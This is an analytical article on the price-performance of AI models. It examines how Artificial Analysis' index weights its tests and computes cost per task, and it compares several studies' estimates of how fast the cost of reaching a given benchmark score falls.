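| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 3,000 | 15% |
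| HLE-Diamond | Very hard academic questions | 1,000 | 10% |

Most of the tests produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a scale from chess that ranks players by their wins against each other. Other AI models pick the better of two submissions, and a checklist of requirements also affects the rating. To convert this rating to a percentage, the index subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so Claude Sonnet 5.5's 1812 counts as 66%.

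A third of AA-Omniscience's weight rewards a model for declining to answer rather than answering wrongly, which helps some cheap models. Meta's small Muse Ember declines 64% of the questions and gains about four index points this way, while OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.2 Astra gains about two.

The four coding and science tests have between 40 and 132 tasks each and together make up half of the index. For a model that passes about half of those tasks, the random selection of tasks alone gives the index a standard error of up to about 1.5 points, so a one-point lead is close to a tie.

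### Two ways to average the cost

In June 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced cost per task, it described the figure as the total cost of running the index divided by the number of tasks. An update on 30 July raised the estimates slightly. By August Artificial Analysis defined the figure as a weighted average, in which it first works out the average cost of a task within each test and then combines the tests using their index weights:

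cost per task = sum over tests of (weight × cost of the test ÷ tasks in the test)

With version 5's mix of tests, the choice between a simple and a weighted average matters a lot. AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond supply 4,000 of the 5,156 tasks, and a model can answer most of them in one go. If each of those questions costs 5 cents and each of the other tasks costs $5, the simple average is $1.16, because 78% of the tasks are cheap questions. The weighted average is $3.76, because the cheap questions have only 25% of the weight. The weighted average fits the chart better, since the score on the other axis uses the same weights. But it isn't the average price of anything a customer would buy, and it changes when the weights do, even if the models and prices stay the same.

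### The older axis: blended token price

The site's older price axis showed a blended token price, which assumes a fixed mix of tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* currently uses seven parts cached input, two parts fresh input and one part output. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $1, $10 and $50 per million tokens, respectively, so the blended price is $0.70 + $2 + $5 = $7.70 per million tokens.

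Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 looks like a better buy than GPT-6 Astra on this axis. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists $8 for fresh input, a 98% discount for cached input and $40 for output, for a blended price of about $5.70. Fable 5.2 also scores 65 on the index to Astra's 57, so it dominates Astra.

Measuring cost per task reverses the price order of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable costs $26.54 a task, the most of any model on the site, and Astra costs $6.24. Fable no longer dominates Astra, because it scores eight points higher but costs about four times as much.

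The blended price does not reflect the 275 million output tokens that Fable 5.2 generated on the index, almost four times the median. It is also based on an assumed mix of nine input tokens per output token, whereas Fable 5.2 used about 100 input tokens per output token.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reported a 20% cost reduction because Anthropic had cut the prices of fresh input and output by a fifth. But the cost of an index task roughly doubled, from $13.04 with Fable 5.1 to $26.54 with Fable 5.2.

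### The frontier in summer 2026

In July, four companies released leading models within eight days. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gives the costs for every row below except the first. Luna and Sol are the small and large versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Grok comes from SpaceXAI. The words in brackets are reasoning-effort settings.

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
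|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max) | 50 | about $0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | 51 | $0.21 |
| Grok 4.5 (high) | 54 | $0.31 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 59 | $1.04 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $2.75 |

No model in this table dominates another. The line was very flat: GPT-5.6 Sol scored nine points higher than DeepSeek's model but cost about 35 times as much per task. Willison thought DeepSeek's model might be the best value on the market when it came out at the end of July. It scored ten points higher than the previous V4 Flash.

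Some of these models were on the frontier only briefly or not at all. Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July and matched Fable 5 at a lower cost. Kimi K3 was probably not on the frontier if lower effort settings are counted as separate points. By early September, GPT-5.6 Sol at its second-highest effort setting scored 59 at a cost of 63 cents per task.

### The frontier in November 2026

According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's models made up most of the Pareto frontier by 17 November, and the rest were from Anthropic and Meta. Meta's entry was Muse Ember, a small model that costs about a fiftieth as much per task as Meta's larger Muse Wonder.

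| Model | Score | Cost per task | A listed model that dominates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember (xhigh) | 34 | $0.12 | None |
| Muse Ember (max) | 36 | $0.14 | None |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | 57 | about $0.94 | None |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 65 | $26.54 | None |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max) | 33 | $0.60 | Muse Ember |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | 36 | $0.41 | Muse Ember |
| Muse Wonder (max) | 44 | $6.95 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
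| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 | $6.24 | GPT-6.2 Sol |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Sol is an estimate based on Artificial Analysis' statement that it costs about 15% as much as GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 62, is almost certainly on the line too. Only Fable 5.2 scores higher, so GPT-6.2 Astra would miss the line only if a cheaper setting of Fable matched its score without costing more.

Muse Wonder is far from the frontier. GPT-6.2 Sol scores 13 points higher at about a seventh of the cost. Muse Ember costs 66% less per task than Claude Haiku 5.5, but this advantage would barely show on the old axis because its blended price is only about 5% lower. The two models have the same prices for fresh input and output. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) explains that Ember's cached input is 60% cheaper and that it uses about a third as many output tokens.

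The line is much steeper at the cheap end than it was in the summer. Going from Muse Ember to GPT-6.2 Sol multiplies the cost by seven and adds 21 points. The line is still flat near the top, where gaining the last eight points multiplies the cost by 28. A dollar per task buys most of the available performance, and far more than 15 cents does.

### What it costs to run the whole index

Artificial Analysis spent about $100 to run its index on GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, which answered without long reasoning. In February 2026, running it on Claude Opus 4.6, then the leader with a score of 53, cost $2,486. The forum post *AI Intelligence and Benchmarking Cost (Feb 2026)* (2026) lists this figure and $384 for GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that scored only three points lower.

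Fable 5.2 cost far more. Its output tokens alone come to $11,000 at list price. Its 28.3 billion input tokens would add about $4,500 even if all of them had come from the cache. The full bill is therefore at least $15,500, or about $3 for each of the 5,156 tasks. The published cost of $26.54 per task is several times higher because the average is weighted heavily toward the long agent tasks.

Leading models now reason at length, and the tests have changed from mostly short questions to mostly long tasks that use tools, so this 150-fold rise since GPT-4o doesn't mean that the same work costs 150 times as much. Testing the best models has still become much more expensive, which limits how many old models a testing company can afford to rerun.

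### Why scores from different versions do not compare

Artificial Analysis replaces tests when they no longer separate the leading models or when companies might have trained on the questions. In September 2026 it removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because the best models had little room left to improve on it. It also gave more weight to private tests when it announced that change (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The index went through eight versions between June and November 2026, counting small corrections.

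The same model can score very differently in different versions of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) lists Meta's Muse Spark at 52 in April, but its *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) lists the April model at 43 after the June revision. The successor, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 61 at its second-highest effort setting in early September. After the switch to version 5, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* lists it at 37 at the highest setting.

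A model's cost per task also changes between versions of the index. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort cost $3.26 a task on 9 September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) placed all of the model's effort settings on the frontier. It cost $6.24 on version 5 of the index, which has longer tasks and different weights.

The summer and November charts therefore can't be read as a single history. In July a buyer could get a score of 50 for 3 cents, while in November 14 cents bought a score of 36. This is because the new tests are harder and cheap models lose more points on them, not because cheap models became worse and more expensive.

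Version 5 also made the frontier steeper. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol at low and at maximum effort doubled from 10 points to 20. One possible reason is that the long tasks in version 5 need abilities that only the best models have. Another is that some models had trained on material close to the older public tests, and private questions removed that advantage. The wider effort gap favours the first reason, because both effort levels use the same trained model.

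Artificial Analysis rescored mainly recent models on the new tests, not every old one. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model designs, matched 87 of its entries to pages on the Artificial Analysis site and found totals for version 5 of the Intelligence Index for only 15. Some of the site's totals are estimates, pending a proper test. Globaia, which charts AI progress for the public, dropped the index in November because version 5 could no longer be used to show the race from 2023.

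### The Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched a second measure, the Progress Index, on the same day as version 5. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test difficulty and model ability together, so that models evaluated on different tests can be placed on one scale. It has no fixed set of nine tests, so replacing a test does not restart the series.

Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* charts the cost per task on the new Intelligence Index, with one line for each capability threshold. Similar charts track output-token prices, speed and the time a task takes. If progress were accelerating at every price, the cost lines would become steeper on a logarithmic scale at low, middle and high thresholds.

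These lines could be misleading. A threshold's line starts when the first model reaches it, so high thresholds have short histories. Given the early price drops that Roodman and Bye found, prices will usually appear to fall faster for a new high threshold than for an old low one.

The cost axis is the second problem, because item response theory can adjust ability estimates for harder tests but doesn't adjust what a model spends on them. GPT-6 Astra's cost per task nearly doubled between September and October at unchanged token prices. If a line used costs from both versions, the change in the tests would look like a price rise and hide some of the fall in the cost of a given capability. Avoiding this requires costs measured on the same set of tasks.

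### Progress at different prices

The scores and costs Artificial Analysis published between June and early September allow a rough comparison at three budgets. They come from versions 4.1 and 4.1.1, which used the same nine tests.

| Budget per task | June 2026 | Best listed later in the summer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 cents | 44 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 50 (DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, end of July) | 6 |
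| About $1 | 55 (GPT-5.5) | 61 (Muse Spark 1.3, early September) | 6 |
| No limit | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 66 (Claude Fable 5.1, early September) | 6 |

The equal gains are partly a coincidence. Artificial Analysis changed some of its graders in August, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 59 to 61 around then without a new release, so the real gains in the lower two rows may be closer to four points. The gain at 4 cents also took half as long. Either way, cheap models improved at least as fast as expensive ones that summer.

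The cost of a high score also fell. In June, Fable 5 was the only model to score 59 or above, and it cost $2.75 a task on July's figures. By early September, Artificial Analysis listed Muse Spark 1.3 as the cheapest model in that range, at 55 cents. This fivefold fall in under three months is about twice what Roodman and Bye's rate for newly reached scores would predict. It is weak evidence that prices were falling faster than before, because it covers only one score level during an unusual run of launches, and the change of graders helped the later models.

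The top of the frontier moved more in the autumn. On version 5 of the index, the record rose from 59 (Claude Opus 5.5, after a small regrading) to 65 when Fable 5.2 came out in November. OpenAI's Sol models, at around a dollar a task, gained only two points between October and mid-November, although their cost fell by about a quarter. At the cheap end, Muse Ember cut the cost of scoring 36 to a third of Haiku 5.5's.

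Higher spending explains some of Fable 5.2's lead, but probably not all of it. The model costs twice as much per task as Fable 5.1 and scores at least nine points more. Near the top of November's frontier, doubling the cost adds less than two points. Comparing effort settings within a single model suggests a larger gain. Opus 5.5 rises from 35 at low effort to 58 at maximum effort for ten times the cost, an average of about seven points per doubling. Even at that rate, a couple of Fable 5.2's extra points must come from a better model.

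Record costs had already been rising. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, despite a 75% cut in the price of cached input. Together, the two steps made Anthropic's Fable models about 2.4 times as expensive to run in five months, measured on the same tests at each step.

These figures show fast progress at every price but can't establish that it accelerated at every price. Artificial Analysis has published cost per task only since June 2026, and version 5 interrupted the series after four months. Its archive of token prices goes back much further. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined that archive with Epoch AI's data to estimate what older models cost to run on individual benchmarks.

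## Price histories of science, mathematics and coding tests

Researchers have combined old test results with records of token prices, some of which go back to GPT-3 in 2021, to work out what a given score used to cost. Their estimates of how fast that cost falls range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, mostly because they measure different kinds of cost, over different periods and at different score levels.

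### Token prices at a fixed score

The 900-fold figure comes from a study Epoch AI published in March 2025. It covers six tests: GPQA Diamond, the broad multiple-choice exam MMLU, two selections of competition mathematics problems (MATH-500 and MATH level 5), the programming exercises of HumanEval, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers. Prices are per token, averaged with input and output weighted three to one.

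For each test, Epoch took the score of a model that had set a record and used it as a threshold. It then went through later models in order of release and kept each one that reached the threshold at a lower price than every qualifying model before it. Finally it fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices, provided there were at least four. The series for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond looks like this:

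| Release | Model | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The fitted line falls 40-fold a year, while the first and last prices alone would give about 27-fold a year. Most of the fall happened in the six months to May 2024, when the price dropped from $15 to 13 cents. The price hardly changed over the next seven months, so the straight line makes the decline look steadier than it was.

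Across all 21 combinations of test and threshold, prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. They fell slowest for models matching GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model that was already cheap. The fastest decline, for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, is based on four prices within seven months. Over that period, the price fell from $7.50 to 12 cents, or about 62-fold. The 900-fold rate comes from extending the fitted line to a full year, and no series in the data fell that much within an actual year.

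Epoch also reported that price declines had accelerated. When it excluded prices from before January 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, and rates rose even for score levels that models had first reached earlier. This is better evidence of acceleration than a comparison of old and new thresholds, because prices usually fall more slowly as a score level ages, as Roodman and Bye later found, so ageing can't explain the faster declines at old levels. But the GPT-4 series suggests that at least some of the speed-up was a short burst, and Epoch warned at the time that the fastest declines might not persist.

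### Epoch's reservations

Epoch left reasoning models out of the study because their extra tokens would make a comparison by token price misleading. The choice of cost measure mattered less for non-reasoning models. Epoch checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the test, and the largest difference was a yearly price drop of 200-fold instead of 400-fold.

By December 2025 Epoch AI was describing its result more cautiously. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports only that prices fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Two months later, in a note to its essay on inference costs, Epoch AI called the study less than ideal as evidence because it leaves out reasoning models and is probably unusually vulnerable to companies training toward the benchmarks.

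Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, shows why that second worry is serious. It has the final, lowest price in nine of the 21 series, all on science, mathematics or programming tests. It matched GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, but human voters in Chatbot Arena rated it below the older GPT-4 Turbo, so it doesn't appear in the series for GPT-4o's rating there. Epoch's fitted prices for that Arena series imply a fall of roughly 180-fold a year, a fifth of the rate for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond.

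When Zhu removed the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, the ranking of models barely changed (the correlation was 0.998), but the estimated speed of the price decline changed a lot. Inflated scores can make a cheap model appear to have caught up with an expensive one too early, even if they barely change the order of models on a leaderboard.

The February essay suggests that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. One of its examples is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To score about 27%, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million in December. Token use fell almost ninefold, but GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or around fivefold a year.

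### Cost-of-pass

A token price leaves out how many tokens a model uses and how often it fails. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, count both. Their measure is the expected spending for one correct answer:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt ÷ probability that an attempt succeeds

If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 20% of the time needs five attempts on average to solve a problem, so at 2 cents an attempt its cost-of-pass is 10 cents. A model that costs 6 cents an attempt but succeeds 80% of the time has a cost-of-pass of 7.5 cents, which makes it cheaper per success. If a model never solves a problem, its cost-of-pass for that problem is infinite.

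Cost-of-pass combines the two axes of a frontier plot into one number, which is convenient but hides how reliable a model is. A model that costs 1 cent and succeeds 10% of the time has the same cost-of-pass as one that costs 10 cents and always succeeds. Only a user who can recognise a correct answer for free should be indifferent between them. A programmer with good automatic checks can nearly do this, but someone with a physics question usually can't.

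Erol and colleagues track progress by taking the cheapest option for each problem and averaging the costs over all the problems. The options include a human expert, whom they assume to be always right. Suppose an expert charges $15 a problem, and the best model costs 10 cents an attempt. The model solves each of eight problems in ten on half of its attempts and never solves the other two. The eight then cost 20 cents each, and the two left to the expert cost $15 each, for an average of $3.16, of which $3 goes to the expert. If a new model at the same price also solves one of the two hard problems on half of its attempts, the average almost halves to $1.68, even though the problems that AI could already solve cost the same as before.

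On hard tests, the cost measure mostly reflects models learning to solve new problems. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, the average cost with an expert available was $14.01 using GPT-4o and $2.03 using o3-mini. Most of each sum must be expert pay.

Erol and colleagues tested ten models released between May 2024 and February 2025. On MATH-500 the average cost halved every 2.6 months, a 24.5-fold fall per year, and on the 2024 AIME it halved every 7.1 months, a 3.2-fold fall per year. These rates apply only to the part of the cost above a constant floor, which is c in the fitted curve a·e^(−bt) + c. On GPQA Diamond the cost dropped sharply with the first models and then levelled off.

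In mathematics, the largest savings came from reasoning models, which had the highest token prices among those tested. Including them made the final cost 74% lower on MATH-500 and 81% lower on the AIME. Including the cheapest group of models made it 3% and 0.2% lower. Asking an older model the same question three or four times and taking the most common answer didn't reduce the cost-of-pass on any of the tests.

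### The full cost of running three tests

Gundlach and colleagues published *The Price of Progress* in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They estimated the cost of running a whole test, including reasoning tokens, for many more models than earlier studies covered. The tests were GPQA Diamond, a mock AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes real bugs in open-source software.

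Epoch had recorded how many tokens each model used on these tests. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied those counts by the lowest token prices on Artificial Analysis' site, using Internet Archive snapshots from April 2024 to November 2025. If a model's price changed, they added a new data point for it. GPQA Diamond has 138 data points from 93 models, and SWE-bench Verified has only 21 from 19 models. The coding costs are also less reliable. Cached tokens make up a large part of them, and the study used current cache prices for past dates because no archive of older ones existed.

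Companies rarely change the price of a proprietary model once it is on sale; the study found one case in which they did. Prices of unchanged models also moved little in Zhu's larger collection, falling only about 10% a year. Almost all of the decline in price at a given score therefore comes from new models replacing old ones.

The main regression is:

log(cost of the test) = β0 + β1·logit(score) + β2·t

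The coefficient β2 is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost among models with the same score, and the logit is again the logarithm of the odds of success. For their main results, Gundlach and colleagues dropped every model dominated by an earlier one. I call the remaining models the Pareto sample.

| Test | Yearly fall in cost, Pareto sample | 90% interval | Data points | Yearly fall, all models |
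|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 | 3.8-fold |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 | 1.6-fold |

A factor below 1 means the cost rose, so the coding data are compatible with the cost falling 32-fold a year, staying flat, or rising by almost half. The cost clearly fell for science and mathematics, but the size of the fall is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

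Prices fall more slowly across all models than in the Pareto sample. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this is because many companies design for other goals, such as speed. The Pareto filter probably contributes too, because it removes any model if an earlier one was both cheaper and better, which builds some progress into the sample.

### Why these rates are lower than Epoch's

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates differ from Epoch's median of 50-fold. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, they start in April 2024 and so miss the market's first years, and they fit each trend to almost ten times as many models.

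The extra tokens are a convincing reason. The start date explains less than it seems to, because Epoch's median rose when Epoch excluded data from before 2024. The later start does miss most of the burst of price drops in early 2024, when the price of GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond collapsed. The number of models matters because a line fitted to four prices can be extremely steep by chance.

Epoch's choice of thresholds probably adds to the gap. Each of its series begins on the day a model sets a record, and Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest at that point. The regression by Gundlach and colleagues mixes new score levels with old ones.

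### Algorithms, hardware and competition

A price can fall because the technology improves or because sellers accept smaller margins. Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models to separate these causes. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They treat the fall in open-weight prices as technical progress, and any faster fall among proprietary models as the effect of competition.

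They then divided the open-weight trend by 1.43 a year to remove the improvement in hardware, assuming that the cost of a given amount of computation falls 30% a year. They call the result algorithmic progress. It covers everything else that makes a model cheaper to run at a given score, including better training data.

Using the published rates for all Pareto models in place of the proprietary ones, the split is roughly as follows:

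| Test | Total yearly fall | Competition | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 1.15 | 1.43 | 3.2 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 | 2.5 | 1.43 | 3.3 |

The factors in each row multiply to the total. The two estimates for algorithms agree closely, but each has a wide interval, about 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA Diamond. The competition factor is even less certain, because the intervals for open-weight models and for all models overlap heavily on both tests.

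The result also depends on the Pareto filter. Without it, the cost of a given GPQA score among all open-weight models fell only 1.2-fold a year. Adjusting for hardware leaves an algorithmic factor of 0.85, which would mean algorithms got worse. More plausibly, many open-weight models were never competitive on this test. The threefold figure is best understood as the pace among the most efficient models.

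### Faster falls at higher scores

Gundlach and colleagues also grouped models by GPQA score and tracked the cheapest in each group. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. They found no good fit for scores between 40% and 60%, where prices dropped suddenly. Open-weight prices didn't show the same drop, which suggests that competition caused it.

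The bands are ranges of score, not price. A 31-fold fall in price in the highest band means that scores only expensive models could reach were quickly becoming available to buyers with small budgets. This is evidence that progress was not confined to the most expensive systems.

The gap is also weak evidence of acceleration, because the top band was also the newest, and the fast early falls that Roodman and Bye found could produce a gap of about this size without any acceleration. Gundlach and colleagues suggest another explanation, that distillation or mixture-of-experts designs may have reduced costs more for capable models than for weaker ones.

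### Scores at a fixed cost

The same data can show how fast scores rose on a fixed budget. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that the best scores under low spending caps rose more slowly than the overall record and had levelled off by late 2025. On the mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified, scores rose at similar rates under every cap. In one comparison, a 10-cent run of the mock AIME matched the score of a $1 run from three months earlier. At that pace, the cost would fall 10,000-fold in a year, so the example must come from an unusually fast stretch.

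Two more regressions estimate the effect of spending. One relates the logit of the score to time alone, and the other adds the logarithm of cost. If adding cost shrinks the time coefficient, some of the apparent progress came with higher spending.

| Sample | Data points | Logits a year, ignoring cost | Logits a year, controlling for cost | Logits per tenfold rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Pareto | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
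| Mock AIME, Pareto | 42 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Pareto | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| GPQA Diamond, record holders | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Mock AIME, record holders | 5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | −1.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, record holders | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.30 |

A gain of 1.30 logits in a year raises a score from 50% to 79%, and a gain of 0.68 raises it to 66%. Controlling for cost roughly halves the speed of progress on GPQA Diamond. The reduction is 15% on the mock AIME and 19% on SWE-bench Verified, where the difference is well within the margin of error.

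The coefficients also explain why GPQA Diamond stands out. In the straight-line model, scores rise by v + b·g a year, where g is the yearly growth in the logarithm of cost. For the Pareto sample on GPQA Diamond, 1.30 = 0.68 + 0.57 × 1.09, so the cost of the models in the sample grew about twelvefold a year. On the other two tests, it only about doubled. Extra spending raised scores more on the mock AIME, by 1.5 logits for each tenfold increase, but the models in that sample didn't become much more expensive.

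Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved mathematics and coding without directly raising the cost of running a model. This is hard to reconcile with the Epoch essay's argument that reinforcement learning works largely by making longer outputs useful. The contrast could also come from differences in which models reached each Pareto sample.

These regressions also give another estimate of how fast cost falls at a fixed score. On GPQA Diamond, dividing 0.68 by 0.57 gives a fall of 1.19 powers of ten a year, or about 16-fold, while the main regression gave 5.3-fold from the same models. The estimates differ because the main regression treats the scatter in the data as error in cost, while these regressions treat it as error in score. The true rate probably lies between the two, so the choice of equation could explain some of the difference between this study's estimate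 and Roodman and Bye's 13-fold.

### How much of the progress came from spending

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that about half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond is associated with rising costs. This is correct within the Pareto sample, but it is harder to extend to record scores.

In one passage they report that the record trend is 48% higher than the cost-adjusted trend, but this compares coefficients from two different samples, 1.00 for the record holders without a cost control and 0.68 for the Pareto sample with one. Their figures of 12% for SWE-bench Verified and 14% for the mock AIME mix the samples in the same way. Among the GPQA record holders alone, the coefficient is 1.00 with or without the control, so there is no sign that higher spending drove the record.

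Seven data points are also too few to rule it out. Estimates from such small samples are fragile. Among the record holders on the mock AIME, for example, the price coefficient is negative, which would mean that spending more lowers the score, and controlling for cost makes progress look faster.

The halving on GPQA Diamond is also an association. Expensive models in the sample tended to be reasoning models, which differed from earlier ones in their training as well as in how much they wrote. Controlling for cost may therefore understate how much that training improved scores. But customers could get the benefit only by paying for the longer answers, so the adjusted figure is more useful to somebody on a fixed budget.

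Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents a question, with an OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025, to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. At the lower price, all 198 questions cost about 8 cents, which was the median cost of running the test among models that had ever been on the frontier in Gundlach and colleagues' data.

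### The rising cost of the record

While the cost of reaching a fixed score fell, the cost of running whichever model held the top score rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the test. Gundlach and colleagues worry that only users with large budgets could end up with access to the best models.

The range is wide because each test had only five to seven record holders. Later figures are consistent with it. The cost of Anthropic's Fable models rose 2.4-fold over five months of 2026, a rate of about eightfold a year.

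If extra spending helped record holders as much as it helped the Pareto sample, cost growth of 3-fold to 18-fold would add 0.27 to 0.72 logits a year on GPQA Diamond. That is a quarter to nearly three quarters of the record's progress, whereas in the direct regression extra spending accounts for none of it. There is too little data to choose between these estimates.

### Speed and acceleration

None of these regressions can detect acceleration. Each has a single time coefficient, which gives one average rate of change for the 19 months from April 2024 to November 2025. Testing for acceleration would require a rate that can change over time, and testing whether expensive models improved faster would require a rate that can vary with cost.

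Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given score fell 13-fold a year from 2023 onward on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The rate was 16- to 19-fold on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games. Roodman and Bye add that coarser evidence suggests a similar overall rate back to November 2021. If so, the cost fell at a fairly steady pace over the same period in which Epoch found that record scores were rising at an increasing rate.

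The cost of a given score can fall at a steady rate even if scores at a fixed budget don't rise at a steady rate. The yearly fall in cost depends on v/b, where v is how fast scores improve at a given cost and b is how much they gain from extra spending. Reasoning models may well have raised both, since they improved quickly and could also turn longer runs into higher scores. If v and b had both doubled, the cost of a given score would have kept falling at the old rate while the score available at every price rose twice as fast. Testing this would require scores at fixed budgets on an unchanged test, from well before September 2024 as well as after it.

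## WeirdML and Aider Polyglot: two years of coding scores and costs

The WeirdML benchmark is the closest to such a record. In 2025 its author ran old and new models on the same unusual machine-learning problems and noted what each run cost. The results start with GPT-4 in June 2023, so they cover more than a year before the first reasoning models. As a check, the author repeated the analysis on Aider Polyglot, a programming test that also publishes its costs.

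### How the two tests work

Each WeirdML task gives a model a small, unfamiliar dataset and asks for a program that can learn from it. One task is to recognise a shape among 512 scattered points, and another is to predict the result of a beginners' chess game from its moves. The program has two minutes to run on a single graphics card. The model gets five attempts and sees the program's output and accuracy after each of the first four. According to *WeirdML*, the benchmark's page, the score for a run is the best accuracy of the five attempts, and the cost covers all five. Most models get at least five of these runs per task, because results vary a lot between runs. The 2025 analysis used 19 tasks, while the page now averages scores over 17.

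Very low scores partly reflect whether a model can write code that runs at all. On the chess task, for example, a program that always predicts a win for White gets about 50%.

Aider Polyglot consists of 225 hard exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust from the programming education site Exercism. A model that fails an exercise sees the test results and gets a second attempt. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, the published cost is the total for all 225 exercises.

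### How fast the cost of a score fell

GPT-4 cost about 60 cents per WeirdML task. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in December 2024, matched GPT-4's score for about 0.14 cents, a 430-fold reduction.

To estimate a general rate of decline in cost, the author took each accuracy level from 5% to 55%, in steps of five points, and found the cheapest model that reached it in each month. The author divided these costs by the level's initial cost to make the levels comparable, then pooled the results and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost over time, using three kinds of regression. Each regression gives a halving time of h months, so the cost falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) a year.

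| Regression | WeirdML halving time | Yearly fall | Aider halving time | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scatter in cost | 2.37 months | 33-fold | 2.43 months | 31-fold |
| Scatter in both | 1.99 months | 65-fold | 1.41 months | 365-fold |
| All scatter in time | 1.67 months | 146-fold | 1.03 months | 3,200-fold |

The author chose the middle WeirdML estimate as the headline result, with costs halving roughly every two months. All of these rates are faster than the 1.6- to 12-fold yearly declines that Gundlach and colleagues found on other tests.

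### Why the choice of regression matters

The points don't lie exactly on a line, so the fit depends on what one assumes about the scatter. The first row uses ordinary regression, which treats dates as exact and minimises the errors in cost. The last row treats costs as exact and minimises the errors in time. The middle row uses Deming regression, which allows for errors in both. It assumes that the typical error in time, in months, is twice the typical error in cost, in doublings.

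If the points lay exactly on a line, all three methods would give the same halving time. The shortest halving time divided by the longest equals r², the share of the variation in log cost that a straight line in time accounts for. r² is 0.70 for WeirdML and 0.42 for Aider. The Aider estimates differ so widely mainly because Aider costs follow a steady trend much less closely than WeirdML costs do.

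Converting halving times to yearly rates magnifies the differences between them. Aider's longest halving time is 2.4 times its shortest, but its largest yearly factor is about 100 times its smallest. The 3,200-fold figure also comes from little more than a year of results.

The Deming estimates depend heavily on the assumed two-to-one ratio. Recalculating them from the other two halving times with a one-to-one ratio reduces WeirdML's yearly fall from 65-fold to about 42-fold, and Aider's from 365-fold to about 68-fold.

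Ordinary regression seems best because release dates are known to the day and the question is what a score costs at a given time. One could object that launch dates are partly a matter of chance, since a company might easily have released a model two months earlier or later. But the two tests agree closely only under ordinary regression, which gives rates of 31- to 33-fold a year.

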